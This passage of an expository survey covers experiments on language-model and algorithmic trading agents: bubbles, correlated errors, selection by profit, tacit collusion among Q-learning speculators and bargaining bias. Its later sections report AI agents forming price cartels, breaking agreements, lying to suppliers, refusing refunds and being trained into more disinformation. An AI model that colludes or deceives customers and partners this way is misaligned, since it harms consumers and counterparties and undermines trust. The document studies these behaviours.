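The most common design comes from experiments with people, in which prices often climb far above the asset's value and then crash. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) adapted this design for language models. Each of 20 agents starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. In each of 30 rounds, cash earns 5% interest and every share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. After the last round, the experimenters buy back each share for 14 units of cash.

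A share is worth 14 in every round. At that price, its average dividend of 0.7 is a 5% return, the same as cash, and the buyback returns the purchase price. A trader who pays 20 earns only 3.5% a round and loses 6 at the end, unless they first resell the share at a high price.

The agents submit orders, such as an offer to buy two shares at 13 or less, and all trades happen at the price that maximizes the number of shares traded. The agents also forecast future prices, earn a bonus for good forecasts, and write notes for themselves to read in later rounds.

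Mispricing moves wealth between agents, since each share sold at 20 transfers 6 units of value from buyer to seller. But agents can't borrow or sell shares they don't own, so an accurate agent that sells its four shares at 20 gains 24 units, on starting wealth of 156, and then can only wait for the price to fall. In the betting market, it could have bet against the others in every round.

### Stable prices and bubbles

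Henning and colleagues first filled each market with copies of a single model. They tested six models, all released by 2024, and prices mostly stayed much closer to 14 than they did in 19 markets with human traders. *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) tested 14 models in almost the same market and found large bubbles with some of them.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a different kind of market, where six agents only forecast prices. The price in each period is

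(average forecast of the next price + 3)/1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% is the interest rate, so the asset is worth 60. The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula. Their pay depends on the accuracy of their forecasts.

The table compares the single-model markets in the three experiments. For the first two experiments, the typical error is the square root of the average squared gap between the price and the asset's value.

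| | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui | Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and rounds | 20 agents, 30 rounds | 20 agents, 20 rounds | 6 agents, 50 rounds |
| Value of the asset | 14 | 14 | 60 |
| Most accurate prices | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, typical error 0.7 | DeepSeek V3, typical error 0.03 | Gemini-3-Flash, always 60 |
| Least accurate prices | GPT-3.5, typical error 5.1 | Llama 3.1 70B, typical error 10.7 | o3-mini and OLMO-Think, bubbles in every run |
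| People in the same design | Typical error 20.7 | Not tested | Bubbles in five of six markets |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, the typical error fell from 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B to 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles occur only with models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a trend but don't calculate that the asset is worth 60. In their markets, Qwen3-14B produced bubbles with its reasoning mode on and none with it off. Some of the stronger models also recognised the experiment, whose original version dates from 2008, and this may have helped them.

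The same model can behave very differently in similar markets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error was 0.7 in Henning and colleagues' experiment and 4.3 in Ouyang and Sui's, while GPT-4o's was 0.9 and 5.3. Ouyang and Sui told their agents that a share was always worth exactly 14, which should have made the task easier. Henning and colleagues left their agents to work this out, but warned them that shares bought for more than 14 might end up being worth only 14. Their prompt also limited orders to a range of prices, while Ouyang and Sui's template only required a price above zero. Neither experiment varied these differences one at a time, so any of them could matter, and so could chance.

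Ouyang and Sui tested whether instructions could change the size of a bubble. The price averaged about 17 with their usual prompt, about 22 when they told every agent to chase trends, and about 15 when they told every agent to pay less attention to trends and more to the asset's value. A developer could therefore remove much of this bias by editing a prompt.

### Extrapolation and the disposition effect

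The agents in Ouyang and Sui's markets expected recent price changes to continue. After a 10% rise in one round, they forecast a further rise of roughly 4% to 6% over the next ten rounds, although the asset's underlying value never changed. They also acted on their forecasts more readily than human investors do, which exposes them more to market selection.

Some of the agents that bought in a bubble seem to have known that the share was overpriced. When the price was above 14, they more often wrote in their notes that it was overpriced and that they planned to resell it for more. An agent like this may forecast prices well, and it loses money only if it sells too late.

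Ouyang and Sui also report a disposition effect, a tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. Agents were 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to sell when the price was above what they had paid. However, the analysis treats the agents' first four shares as if they had cost 14 each. For an agent that has bought nothing since, a gain means the price is above 14, and selling is then the right decision. The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Ouyang and Sui allowed for the agents' price forecasts. The disposition effect is weaker evidence of a costly bias than the extrapolation is.

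### Who gains from whom

Single-model markets reveal biases, but selection depends on how different models fare when they trade together. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four agents from each of their six models. Average final wealth ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. An agent that never traded would have ended with about 674 on average.

The models that had priced the asset best on their own didn't end up with the most wealth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished third and GPT-4o fifth, one place behind GPT-3.5, which had been the least accurate. Each model started with 16.7% of the wealth, and after 30 rounds the shares ranged only from 16.4% to 16.9%. At that rate, the wealth of last-place Grok-2 would take about 670 rounds to halve relative to that of first-place Mistral Large. The ranking may also be mostly luck, since there were only three markets. Prices stayed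 near 14 in two of them, so the agents had few mistakes to profit from.

Saxena and colleagues found larger differences in earnings, but agents didn't earn more for knowing what the asset was worth. In their market, the price moves toward the forecast that most agents share. If five agents forecast 80 and the sixth forecasts 60, the correct value, the price is about 75.9. Each of the five is off by about 4.1 and earns roughly 850 of a possible 1,300 points, while the sixth is off by 15.9 and earns nothing.

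One experiment placed a single stronger model, either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini, among five Qwen3-14B agents, which follow trends. On their own, both stronger models had kept the price at or near 60. Among the trend followers, both began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash switched quickly and tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned an average of 536 points a period, while the Qwen3-14B agents in its markets earned 388. GPT-5 Mini switched more gradually and earned 320, while the Qwen3-14B agents in its markets earned 406.

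The researchers pay the agents in this experiment, so no wealth passes between the agents. But an owner who kept whichever agent earned most would drop GPT-5 Mini and keep Gemini-3-Flash, even though Gemini-3-Flash made prices less stable. Bubbles formed and collapsed faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market, taking about six periods to form compared with about nine with GPT-5 Mini.

Accurate models may also fail to keep prices accurate. Saxena and colleagues mixed six models, only two of which had produced bubbles on their own, and bubbles still formed in about half of 50 runs. In Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, pricing errors often fell between those each model produced alone, but some mixtures were about as inaccurate as the worse model.

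### Agents that keep to a losing strategy

Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini were free to change their methods because they were told only to maximise their earnings. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) instead gave GPT-4o agents roles such as value investor, trend follower or optimist. The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money.

A human trader who keeps losing may change strategy or quit. An agent that faithfully follows its instructions does neither, so it resembles the theorems' traders with fixed beliefs. Losses may shrink its share of the wealth, but only its owner can rewrite its instructions or switch it off. The mistake may be the owner's, and the agent may be well aligned in the sense that it does what its owner asked.

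An owner may not notice that an agent has overpaid for shares if the market price stays too high. In one of Lopez-Lira's markets, shares were worth $28 but started at $56, and after 15 rounds the price was still well above $28. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28. The choice of agents may explain the difference, since two of the eight were optimists and none were pessimists. The agents also couldn't sell shares they didn't own, which limited how much they could bet on a fall.

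These markets had no final buyback, so Lopez-Lira valued each agent's shares at the latest market price. At the opening price of $56, an agent's 10,000 shares counted as $560,000, twice what their dividends justified. As long as the price stayed high, the agent would look rich to an owner who checked its account, even though its shares were overpriced.

### Trades that never happen

Agents can also do badly without being wrong about what an asset is worth. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. It uses a double auction, in which buyers and sellers post offers and either side can accept the other's best one. Each of the 11 buyers has a private maximum price, and each of the 11 sellers has a private minimum. In equilibrium, six trades take place at $2.00 and the traders make all the possible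 gains from trade. None of the traders knows this equilibrium, but Smith's human traders came close to it within five rounds.

Struski and colleagues found that prices strayed further from $2.00 when the traders were language models than when they were people. In the fifth round, the gap was 3.5% of that price for people, 11.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 28.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, had the smallest gap among them and also captured the largest share of the possible gains in that round, at 91%, compared with 67% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

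Most of the agents' offers improved on the previous one by a single cent, and each round allowed only 300 turns. If the best bid and the best ask start $1 apart, closing the gap in one-cent steps takes about 100 turns, so three such trades use up the round. The GPT-5.4 agents, which usually waited to trade until the gap had almost closed, averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round. They knew that turns were limited but not what the limit was, and a longer round might have allowed more trades.

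Selection would have trouble correcting this behaviour if every agent in the market behaves the same way. When a buyer and a seller fail to trade, both miss a profit, but no rival collects it. An agent that accepted a reasonable offer early could do well, but selection can favour such an agent only if the market already contains one.

A market's disclosure rules can also affect how well models trade. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested six pairings of four newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, in double auctions. All six pairings did 4.9 to 14.6 points worse when the market disclosed full information than when it disclosed only coarse information.

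### Shared errors

If different models made unrelated mistakes, many of the mistakes would cancel out in the price. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' mistakes are unrelated. The researchers showed seven models the same 64 market situations and recorded what each one traded. They then removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's value, and compared the remainder across models.

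More capable models were more similar to each other in this remaining part. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The comparison covers 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be.

The similarity limits what a larger crowd can achieve. If each of N agents makes errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

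(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the average of an unlimited number of them, so about half of the variance remains however many models are averaged.

Agreement between models helps prices track an asset's value when the models are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which the value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. Prices followed the value more closely as language models replaced more of the traders who placed random orders. Ross and colleagues then showed every agent eight comments a round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times those in a market of random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is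 worse than chance. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so part of the effect may come from agents following instructions. Other shared inputs can also influence many agents at once. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (T.J., 2026) reports that a leaderboard's top-three cut-off affected what live agents picked.

### Why selection can't remove a shared error

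In the betting market, selection can't favor one agent over another if both assign the same probabilities. If agents share only part of an error, selection acts on the part they don't share.

Suppose the true chance of rain is 60%, but every agent reads a misleading report that raises its estimate by 15 points. Smaller individual errors lower one agent's estimate to 70% and raise another's to 80%. The second agent loses its wealth to the first, and if they start with equal wealth, the price moves from 75% to 70% and stays there. Competition has removed the worse agent, but the survivor still overestimates the chance of rain by 10 points because of the misleading report.

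Only a trader who doesn't share the error could correct the price. In the simulation with false comments, the only traders other than the language models placed random orders, so nobody could exploit the mistake.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studied shared errors in a market where wealth carried over between questions. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Each started with $100 and kept its winnings through 50 questions, so agents that had been right more often could bet more later. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, but having ten traders and moving money to the more successful ones did little to improve accuracy.

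This is what the formula for shared errors predicts. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, and ten agents with that correlation are worth

10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4

independent forecasters. A thousand copies would also be worth about 1.4. The copies usually failed on the same questions, so the richer ones had mostly been luckier than the others. Many of the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more similar than they would be elsewhere.

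Part of the similarity comes from preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, this stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78% but also raised the correlation between copies' errors from 0.47 to 0.75. An owner choosing a single agent would want the preference-optimised version, but if every owner chose it, the market would have fewer independent opinions.

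Using different models helps somewhat. Across four small models from different companies, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Ross and colleagues found that sharing a company made no significant difference, which is compatible with this result because they compared different models, not copies of one model.

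Even in a market with several model families, one family may place most of the orders. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families and changed only the wording of the news. When a layoff announcement came with an explanation, the Mistral agents traded on 75% of opportunities, up from 14%. Their share of all orders rose from 17.5% to 57%, although they were only a third of the agents. In a later experiment with six other events, adding one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the same facts shifted about a fifth of trading decisions from one family to another.

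The experiments didn't measure whether this made prices more or less accurate. But if the agents with better forecasts decide not to trade, they gain nothing from the others' mistakes, so the market can't move wealth towards them.

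## Simulations in which poor learning, collusion or deception pays

Agents can profit from a shared fault if someone else bears the cost. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market where this happens in two ways. When there is little random trading, the algorithms learn to punish each other for trading aggressively. When there is a lot, they wrongly learn that aggressive trading doesn't pay. Either way, they earn more than they would by competing.

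### The simulated market

In each period, traders exchange a new asset that pays out its value at the end. The value averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Two speculators know the value in advance. Noise traders place random orders, and investors who ignore news buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders and sets the price. In the main experiments, each unit that a speculator buys raises the price by about 0.002.

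Suppose the asset is worth 2 and the noise traders happen to stay out. The model's formulas then give these results:

| | A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B compete | 167 | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| A and B act as a cartel | 125 | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| A breaks ranks | 187.5 | 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

A cartel earns more by buying less, which keeps the price further from the asset's value. Dou and colleagues measure collusion with an index that is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at the profits of a perfect cartel:

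(actual profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit).

Two speculators gain little by colluding, since even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more than competitors do. With nine speculators, a perfect cartel would earn about 2.8 times as much as competitors.

Each speculator uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The algorithm keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for 15 order sizes in every situation, where a situation consists of the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price. After each trade, it updates one entry:

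new estimate = 99% × old estimate + 1% × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

The 1% is called the forgetting rate. The algorithm starts by choosing orders at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates. The speculators can't communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

### Punishment when noise is low

With almost no noise trading, the index averaged about 0.75, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are as the variance of the speculators' orders divided by that of the noise traders' orders. In the model, an index of 0.75 corresponds to speculators' orders seven-eighths as large as under competition, which would lower this measure to about 77% of its competitive level. A perfect cartel would lower it to 56%.

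The algorithms reach this outcome in stages. While they choose at random, they learn higher profit estimates for large orders than for small ones in every situation, so both speculators begin by trading aggressively. This pushes the price far from 1, and their estimates for situations that follow an extreme price fall to the low profits of competition. Occasionally both place small orders, which produces a moderate price. A large order in the next period leads back to the less profitable situation, so its estimate falls below that of a small order. Both speculators then switch to small orders after moderate prices and earn more, but they still place large orders after extreme prices.

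The competition that follows a speculator's deviation works as a punishment, although neither algorithm represents it as one. In the example, a speculator gains 7.8 in the period when it deviates, but each period of competition costs it 6.9 on average, so two such periods outweigh the gain.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected noise orders after the algorithms had finished learning. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% set off similarly aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker reaction in the one after. When the researchers removed the previous price from the algorithms' tables, the index fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the reaction to prices sustains the extra profit.

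But this kind of collusion requires very little noise trading. In this experiment, the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the speculators typically traded more than 100 units. Punishment remained the main mechanism only up to a standard deviation of about 3. The collusion also requires many investors who ignore news. Without them, the market maker would infer the asset's value from the orders it sees, so speculators would have to trade cautiously to hide what they know, and noise would dominate the price.

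### A learning bias when noise is high

As noise increases, collusive profits fall and then rise. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes the middle range of noise as free of collusion. When the noise had a standard deviation of 100, each speculator earned about 54 a period, as much as in the quiet market, but neither reacted when the other traded aggressively.

Suppose a speculator places a large buy order and noise traders happen to buy heavily in the same period. The price jumps, and the speculator loses money. Its algorithm lowers its estimate of the profit from large orders and stops choosing them, so no later result corrects the estimate. If the noise traders had sold instead, the large order would have been very profitable. The algorithm would have raised its estimate and kept choosing large orders, and later results would have brought the estimate back down.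 The algorithm therefore corrects estimates that are too high but tends to leave those that are too low. This problem is worst for large orders, because noise affects their profits more.

A forgetting rate of 1% makes each estimate roughly an average of the last 200 results. In the example, if the other speculator orders 125 units, moving from 125 units to the next order size adds about 0.9 to expected profit. But noise typically shifts the estimate by about 1.8, so the algorithm can easily rank the two orders wrongly. When Dou and colleagues lowered the forgetting rate, the algorithms learned better and most of the collusion disappeared, with the index falling from between 0.8 and 0.9 at the highest rate to between 0.1 and 0.2 at the lowest.

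The speculators' gains come from the other traders. In the quiet market, the investors who ignored news lost about 108 per period and noise traders roughly broke even. In the noisy market, the investors lost about 88 and the noise traders about 20. These groups never run out of money in the model, so they correspond to Friedman's changing body of amateurs.

### Whether an unbiased trader would end the collusion

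The learning bias pays only if both speculators have it. If speculator A learned the true profits while B kept ordering 125 units, A would order 187.5 and earn 70.3, while B would earn 46.9, less than under competition. B wouldn't retaliate, because it doesn't react to A's trading. An owner who compared the two accounts would keep A, so selection by profit would favour the better learner. An owner with only two equally biased traders to compare would see unusually high profits and have no reason to replace either.

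A newcomer could also end the collusion. If a third speculator with the same information joined two that each kept ordering 125 units, its best order would also be 125 units. Three competing speculators would each order the same amount, so the newcomer would restore competition and halve the other two's profits, even if those two learned nothing.

Dou and colleagues accept that a better algorithm could disrupt this kind of collusion, but they doubt that speculators would adopt one, because rivals would upgrade in response until none of them earned much. In one experiment, the algorithms learned which forgetting rate to use, and they often settled on less accurate learning even though each could have gained by improving alone. Their argument applies to traders that already share the collusive profits. A newcomer has none to lose, although it would still need the speculators' private information.

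In the main experiments, all the speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues also tried different forgetting rates and a market maker that used Q-learning, and conclude that identical algorithms help collusion but aren't necessary. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) add that the speculators' learning biases have to be somewhat similar. They also raised the number of speculators from two to nine. The index fell in the quiet market once there were at least four speculators, but they report that it rose in the noisy market, although under their theory it should have fallen.

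The experiments do not show how Q-learners would fare against other kinds of agent, such as language models, or in a market where unprofitable traders go broke. Learning was also slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second, even 20 million periods would take about 230 days. Real trading agents would probably have to do most of this learning in simulation, against rivals that may behave differently from those they later meet.

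### Planning algorithms and bubbles

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, studies algorithmic speculators that plan ahead, anticipating how their current trades will affect later prices. The market also contains trend-followers and arbitrageurs with a limited ability to bet against mispricing. When an asset's value increases, the speculators buy together and push its price above that value. Trend-followers then buy as well, and the speculators sell at their expense as the price returns to the asset's value.

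This is harder to sustain than trading less. Once a bubble is large, each speculator has a reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little way to punish a speculator who deviates. The planning algorithms overcame both problems with a more elaborate set of price triggers, again without communicating. Goldstein contrasts them with the simpler Q-learners, which only react to past results and don't amplify prices this way.

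More capable agents therefore made prices less stable, even though they knew what the asset was worth. The scheme depends on strong trend-following, so it would stop being profitable if the trend-followers went broke and nobody replaced them. AI agents could replace them, since the language-model traders in Ouyang and Sui's experiments also expected price rises to continue.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

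Deception can also spread because an audience rewards it. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain*, their name for competitive success at the cost of alignment. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful and used GPT-4o to check the messages for misconduct.

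The table gives results for the second version. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task and type of misconduct | Model | Win rate | Misconduct before | Misconduct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
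| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou emphasise relative changes, which make some effects sound larger than they are. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 189%, from about 17 posts to 49 on the 1,024 test stories, which is unlikely to be chance. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Success and misconduct also didn't always rise together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but gained barely any customers. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour rose in both models, so the overall pattern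 still points towards more misconduct.

The checks also count errors that may not be deceptive. In one example counted as disinformation, the model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78. A clearer example is a sales pitch that described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

El and Zou compare the trained models with the untrained ones, so their results don't separate the effect of the audience's choices from that of further training on the model's own writing. Pilgrim and colleagues could estimate a similar effect in their arithmetic market because they also removed agents at random. The simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't return a product or warn others about it. Real people chose the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This suggests that the gain in appeal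 carries over to people, but not that the false claims caused the gain.

### Simulated businesses

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test of whether an AI agent can run a business. The agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. Andon Labs, which developed the test, published a run in mid-2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could email each other under pseudonyms.

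Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the agents were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. This reduced its profit on each bottle from 65 cents to 64, so the cut would increase Sol's total profit if its sales rose by more than about 1.6%. But Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5, not Sol, had the highest average balance, at $11,182.

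Results for other models are mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the company found no deception by Opus 4.8, which formed fewer price cartels than its predecessors but performed worse. A customer who chose between these models by profit would pick an older, less honest one. In an earlier Arena run, however, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, who was citing Andon Labs' results and whose company makes GPT-5.5.

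Misconduct didn't make Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 especially successful either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in an Arena run against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. But Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* summarises its performance as disappointing.

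These comparisons can't show how much an agent earns from misconduct, because the models also differ in skill. A better test would run the same model with and without the ability to collude. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that misconduct was more pronounced in the Arena than in the single-agent version, which suggests that competition or the ability to communicate encourages it. The agents also knew they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real business.

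### Detection and penalties

Selection by profit favours whatever behaviour is profitable under the enforced rules. Misconduct is profitable on average if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection.

Suppose each sale in El and Zou's experiment were worth $10. Against the original model, the trained Llama model would make about 5.9 more sales per 100 pitches than if the two were evenly matched, worth $59, and write about 0.32 more misleading pitches. An expected penalty of about $185 per misleading pitch would cancel the gain. If the authorities caught one in a hundred, the fine would have to be about $18,500. But the owner would do better to screen out the misleading pitches than to go back to the original model, because only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches were misleading and most of the extra sales would remain. A large enough penalty would make the screening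 worth its cost.

Collusion is harder to penalise if the agents never discuss it. Goldstein notes that regulators have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent. The vending agents' emails would provide this, but the Q-learners leave no such evidence. A regulator with access to the trading algorithms could instead repeat Dou and colleagues' experiment by moving the price slightly and checking whether the algorithms respond with aggressive trading. This would detect the punishment strategy but miss the learning bias, because the biased traders don't respond. To find the bias, the regulator would have to know what the traders knew and work out how much they would have traded under competition.

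## Negotiating agents: experiments and the theory of useful bias

In the rain bet, an agent's mistake has no effect on the weather, so it can only cost the agent money. In a negotiation, the result depends on what the other side thinks the agent will accept. An agent that overrates its alternatives may refuse good offers, but an opponent that knows this may offer it better terms. A negotiation may also have no market price that would reveal a mistake, because the two sides can settle on any price that leaves both better off than no deal.

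### A bargaining example

Suppose a seller could get $120 for a used bike from a dealer, and a buyer could get an equally good bike elsewhere for $200. If their agents both know this and split the gain equally, the price is $160 and each side gains $40.

Now suppose the seller's agent wrongly believes that the dealer would pay $180. It won't accept less than that, so the only possible prices are between $180 and $200. If the agents split the difference, the price is $190, and the seller gains $70 and the buyer $10. The buyer's agent may know that the dealer would pay only $120, but this doesn't help the buyer if the seller's agent would still refuse a lower price.

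A buyer's agent can make the same kind of mistake. If it estimates that the bike is available elsewhere for $140, it pays only $130 when the seller's agent is accurate. But if both agents are biased, the seller's agent will accept no less than $180 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $140, so they make no deal.

| | Gain against an accurate agent | Gain against a biased agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent | $40 | $10 |
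| Biased agent | $70 | $0 |

If agents meet at random and a fraction x of them are biased, the average gains are

accurate agent: 40(1 − x) + 10x = 40 − 30x

biased agent: 70(1 − x) = 70 − 70x.

Biased and accurate agents earn the same when x = 3/4. Biased agents earn more than accurate ones when their share is below this and less when it is above, so selection by profit leads to a market in which three-quarters of the agents are biased. In that market, 56% of negotiations fail and both types gain $17.50 per negotiation on average, compared with $40 if every agent were accurate.

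Agents with smaller biases can do better. In this market, an agent that was wrong by $20 instead of $60 would gain $27.50 on average, because it could still make deals with the most stubborn agents. If every agent is wrong by $40, buyers and sellers both treat $160 as their limit, so they trade at that price and gain as much as accurate agents would. An accurate newcomer would gain only $20 against them, and a more stubborn one would get no deal, so selection would keep the bias. But the bias would also prevent less valuable trades. If the buyer's real alternative cost $190, two agents with this bias would not reach a deal.

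*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) reaches a similar result for a broad class of bargaining rules. The population ends up moderately tough. *Learning to Like What You Have* (Huck, Kirchsteiger and Oechssler, 2003) uses the same reasoning to explain the endowment effect, in which people demand much more for something they own than they would pay to get it. Overvaluing a possession strengthens its owner's bargaining position, and the paper shows that some of this bias survives under many kinds of selection.

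Market rules can affect how much bias survives. Heifetz, Segev and Talley (2004), in *Market Design with Endogenous Preferences*, found that subsidies for completed deals can make bargainers tougher. In the bike example, a $20 subsidy would let both agents be wrong by $50 and still agree, so part of the subsidy's benefit could disappear as tougher agents spread.

### Overconfident traders who move prices

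Bias can help traders in financial markets for a similar reason, if they are large enough to move prices. Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, modelled two informed speculators who may be overconfident. An overconfident speculator trades more on the same news, and a rival who expects this trades less, because the price will probably be worse. The overconfident speculator can then earn more than the rival, and more than with accurate beliefs. This advantage is separate from the one that some biased traders get from taking more risk.

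The earlier example from Dou and colleagues' market, with an asset worth 2 and a starting price of 1, can illustrate this. Suppose an accurate speculator correctly estimates the value at 2, while an overconfident one reads too much into the same good news and estimates it at 2.2. If each speculator anticipates the other's order, the results are:

| | A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
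|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 167 | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Only A overconfident | 233 | 133 | 1.73 | 62.2 | 35.6 |
| Both overconfident | 200 | 200 | 1.80 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

A earns more if it is overconfident, whatever B believes. The same is true of B, so two funds choosing managers would both choose overconfident ones and earn less than if both had chosen accurate ones. Kyle and Wang found that this prisoner's dilemma arises for some parameter values. In the example, the funds' mistakes bring the price closer to the asset's value, which benefits the other traders. Accurate traders who collude do the opposite and keep the price away from that value.

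*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) shows that in almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, some amount of almost any kind of distortion in what a player pursues raises that player's actual payoff. So if more successful types spread, the population doesn't settle on players who simply maximise their actual payoffs. Depending on the game, the useful distortion may be overconfidence or underconfidence.

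A small error shows why. Suppose only A is biased and estimates the asset's value at 2.02. Its larger order would reduce its profit by about 0.09 if B traded as before, but B responds with a smaller order, which raises A's profit by about 1.16. With an estimate of 2.2, the loss is 8.9 and the gain 15.6, so a tenfold increase in the error multiplies the loss by 100 but the gain by only about 13. The loss from a small error is tiny because an accurate trader has already chosen the best order, and small changes around it barely affect profit, but this does not limit the gain from the rival's reaction.

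Heifetz and colleagues also work out how large the bias becomes in one family of games. It settles at

b²α/(4 + 2b − b²),

where α is the profit on the first unit if the rival stays out, and b measures how much the rival's actions affect a player's profit relative to its own. In the speculators' market, α is 1. As b approaches 1, the bias approaches 0.2, which is the overestimate in the table. At b = 0.1 it is only about 0.002, and at b = 0 it disappears. The result is therefore compatible with the theorems that favour accurate traders, since those theorems assume that no trader affects prices.

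### Whether the opponent can see the bias

Stubbornness helps only if the opponent adjusts to it. Suppose the dealer would pay $120, but a biased seller's agent believes the dealer would pay $180. If the buyer's agent can't tell a biased agent from an accurate one, it makes both the same final offer. At any price between $120 and $180, the accurate agent accepts and gains, while the biased one refuses and has to sell to the dealer for $120. At higher prices, both accept and gain the same amount, so the biased agent never does better than the accurate one.

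Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, showed that a stable outcome must be efficient if players can see each other's preferences. If they can't, it must be a Nash equilibrium, where no player could get a higher actual payoff by changing only their own behavior. But partial visibility may be enough to preserve a bias. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, overconfident players survived when each player saw the other's bias with some random error.

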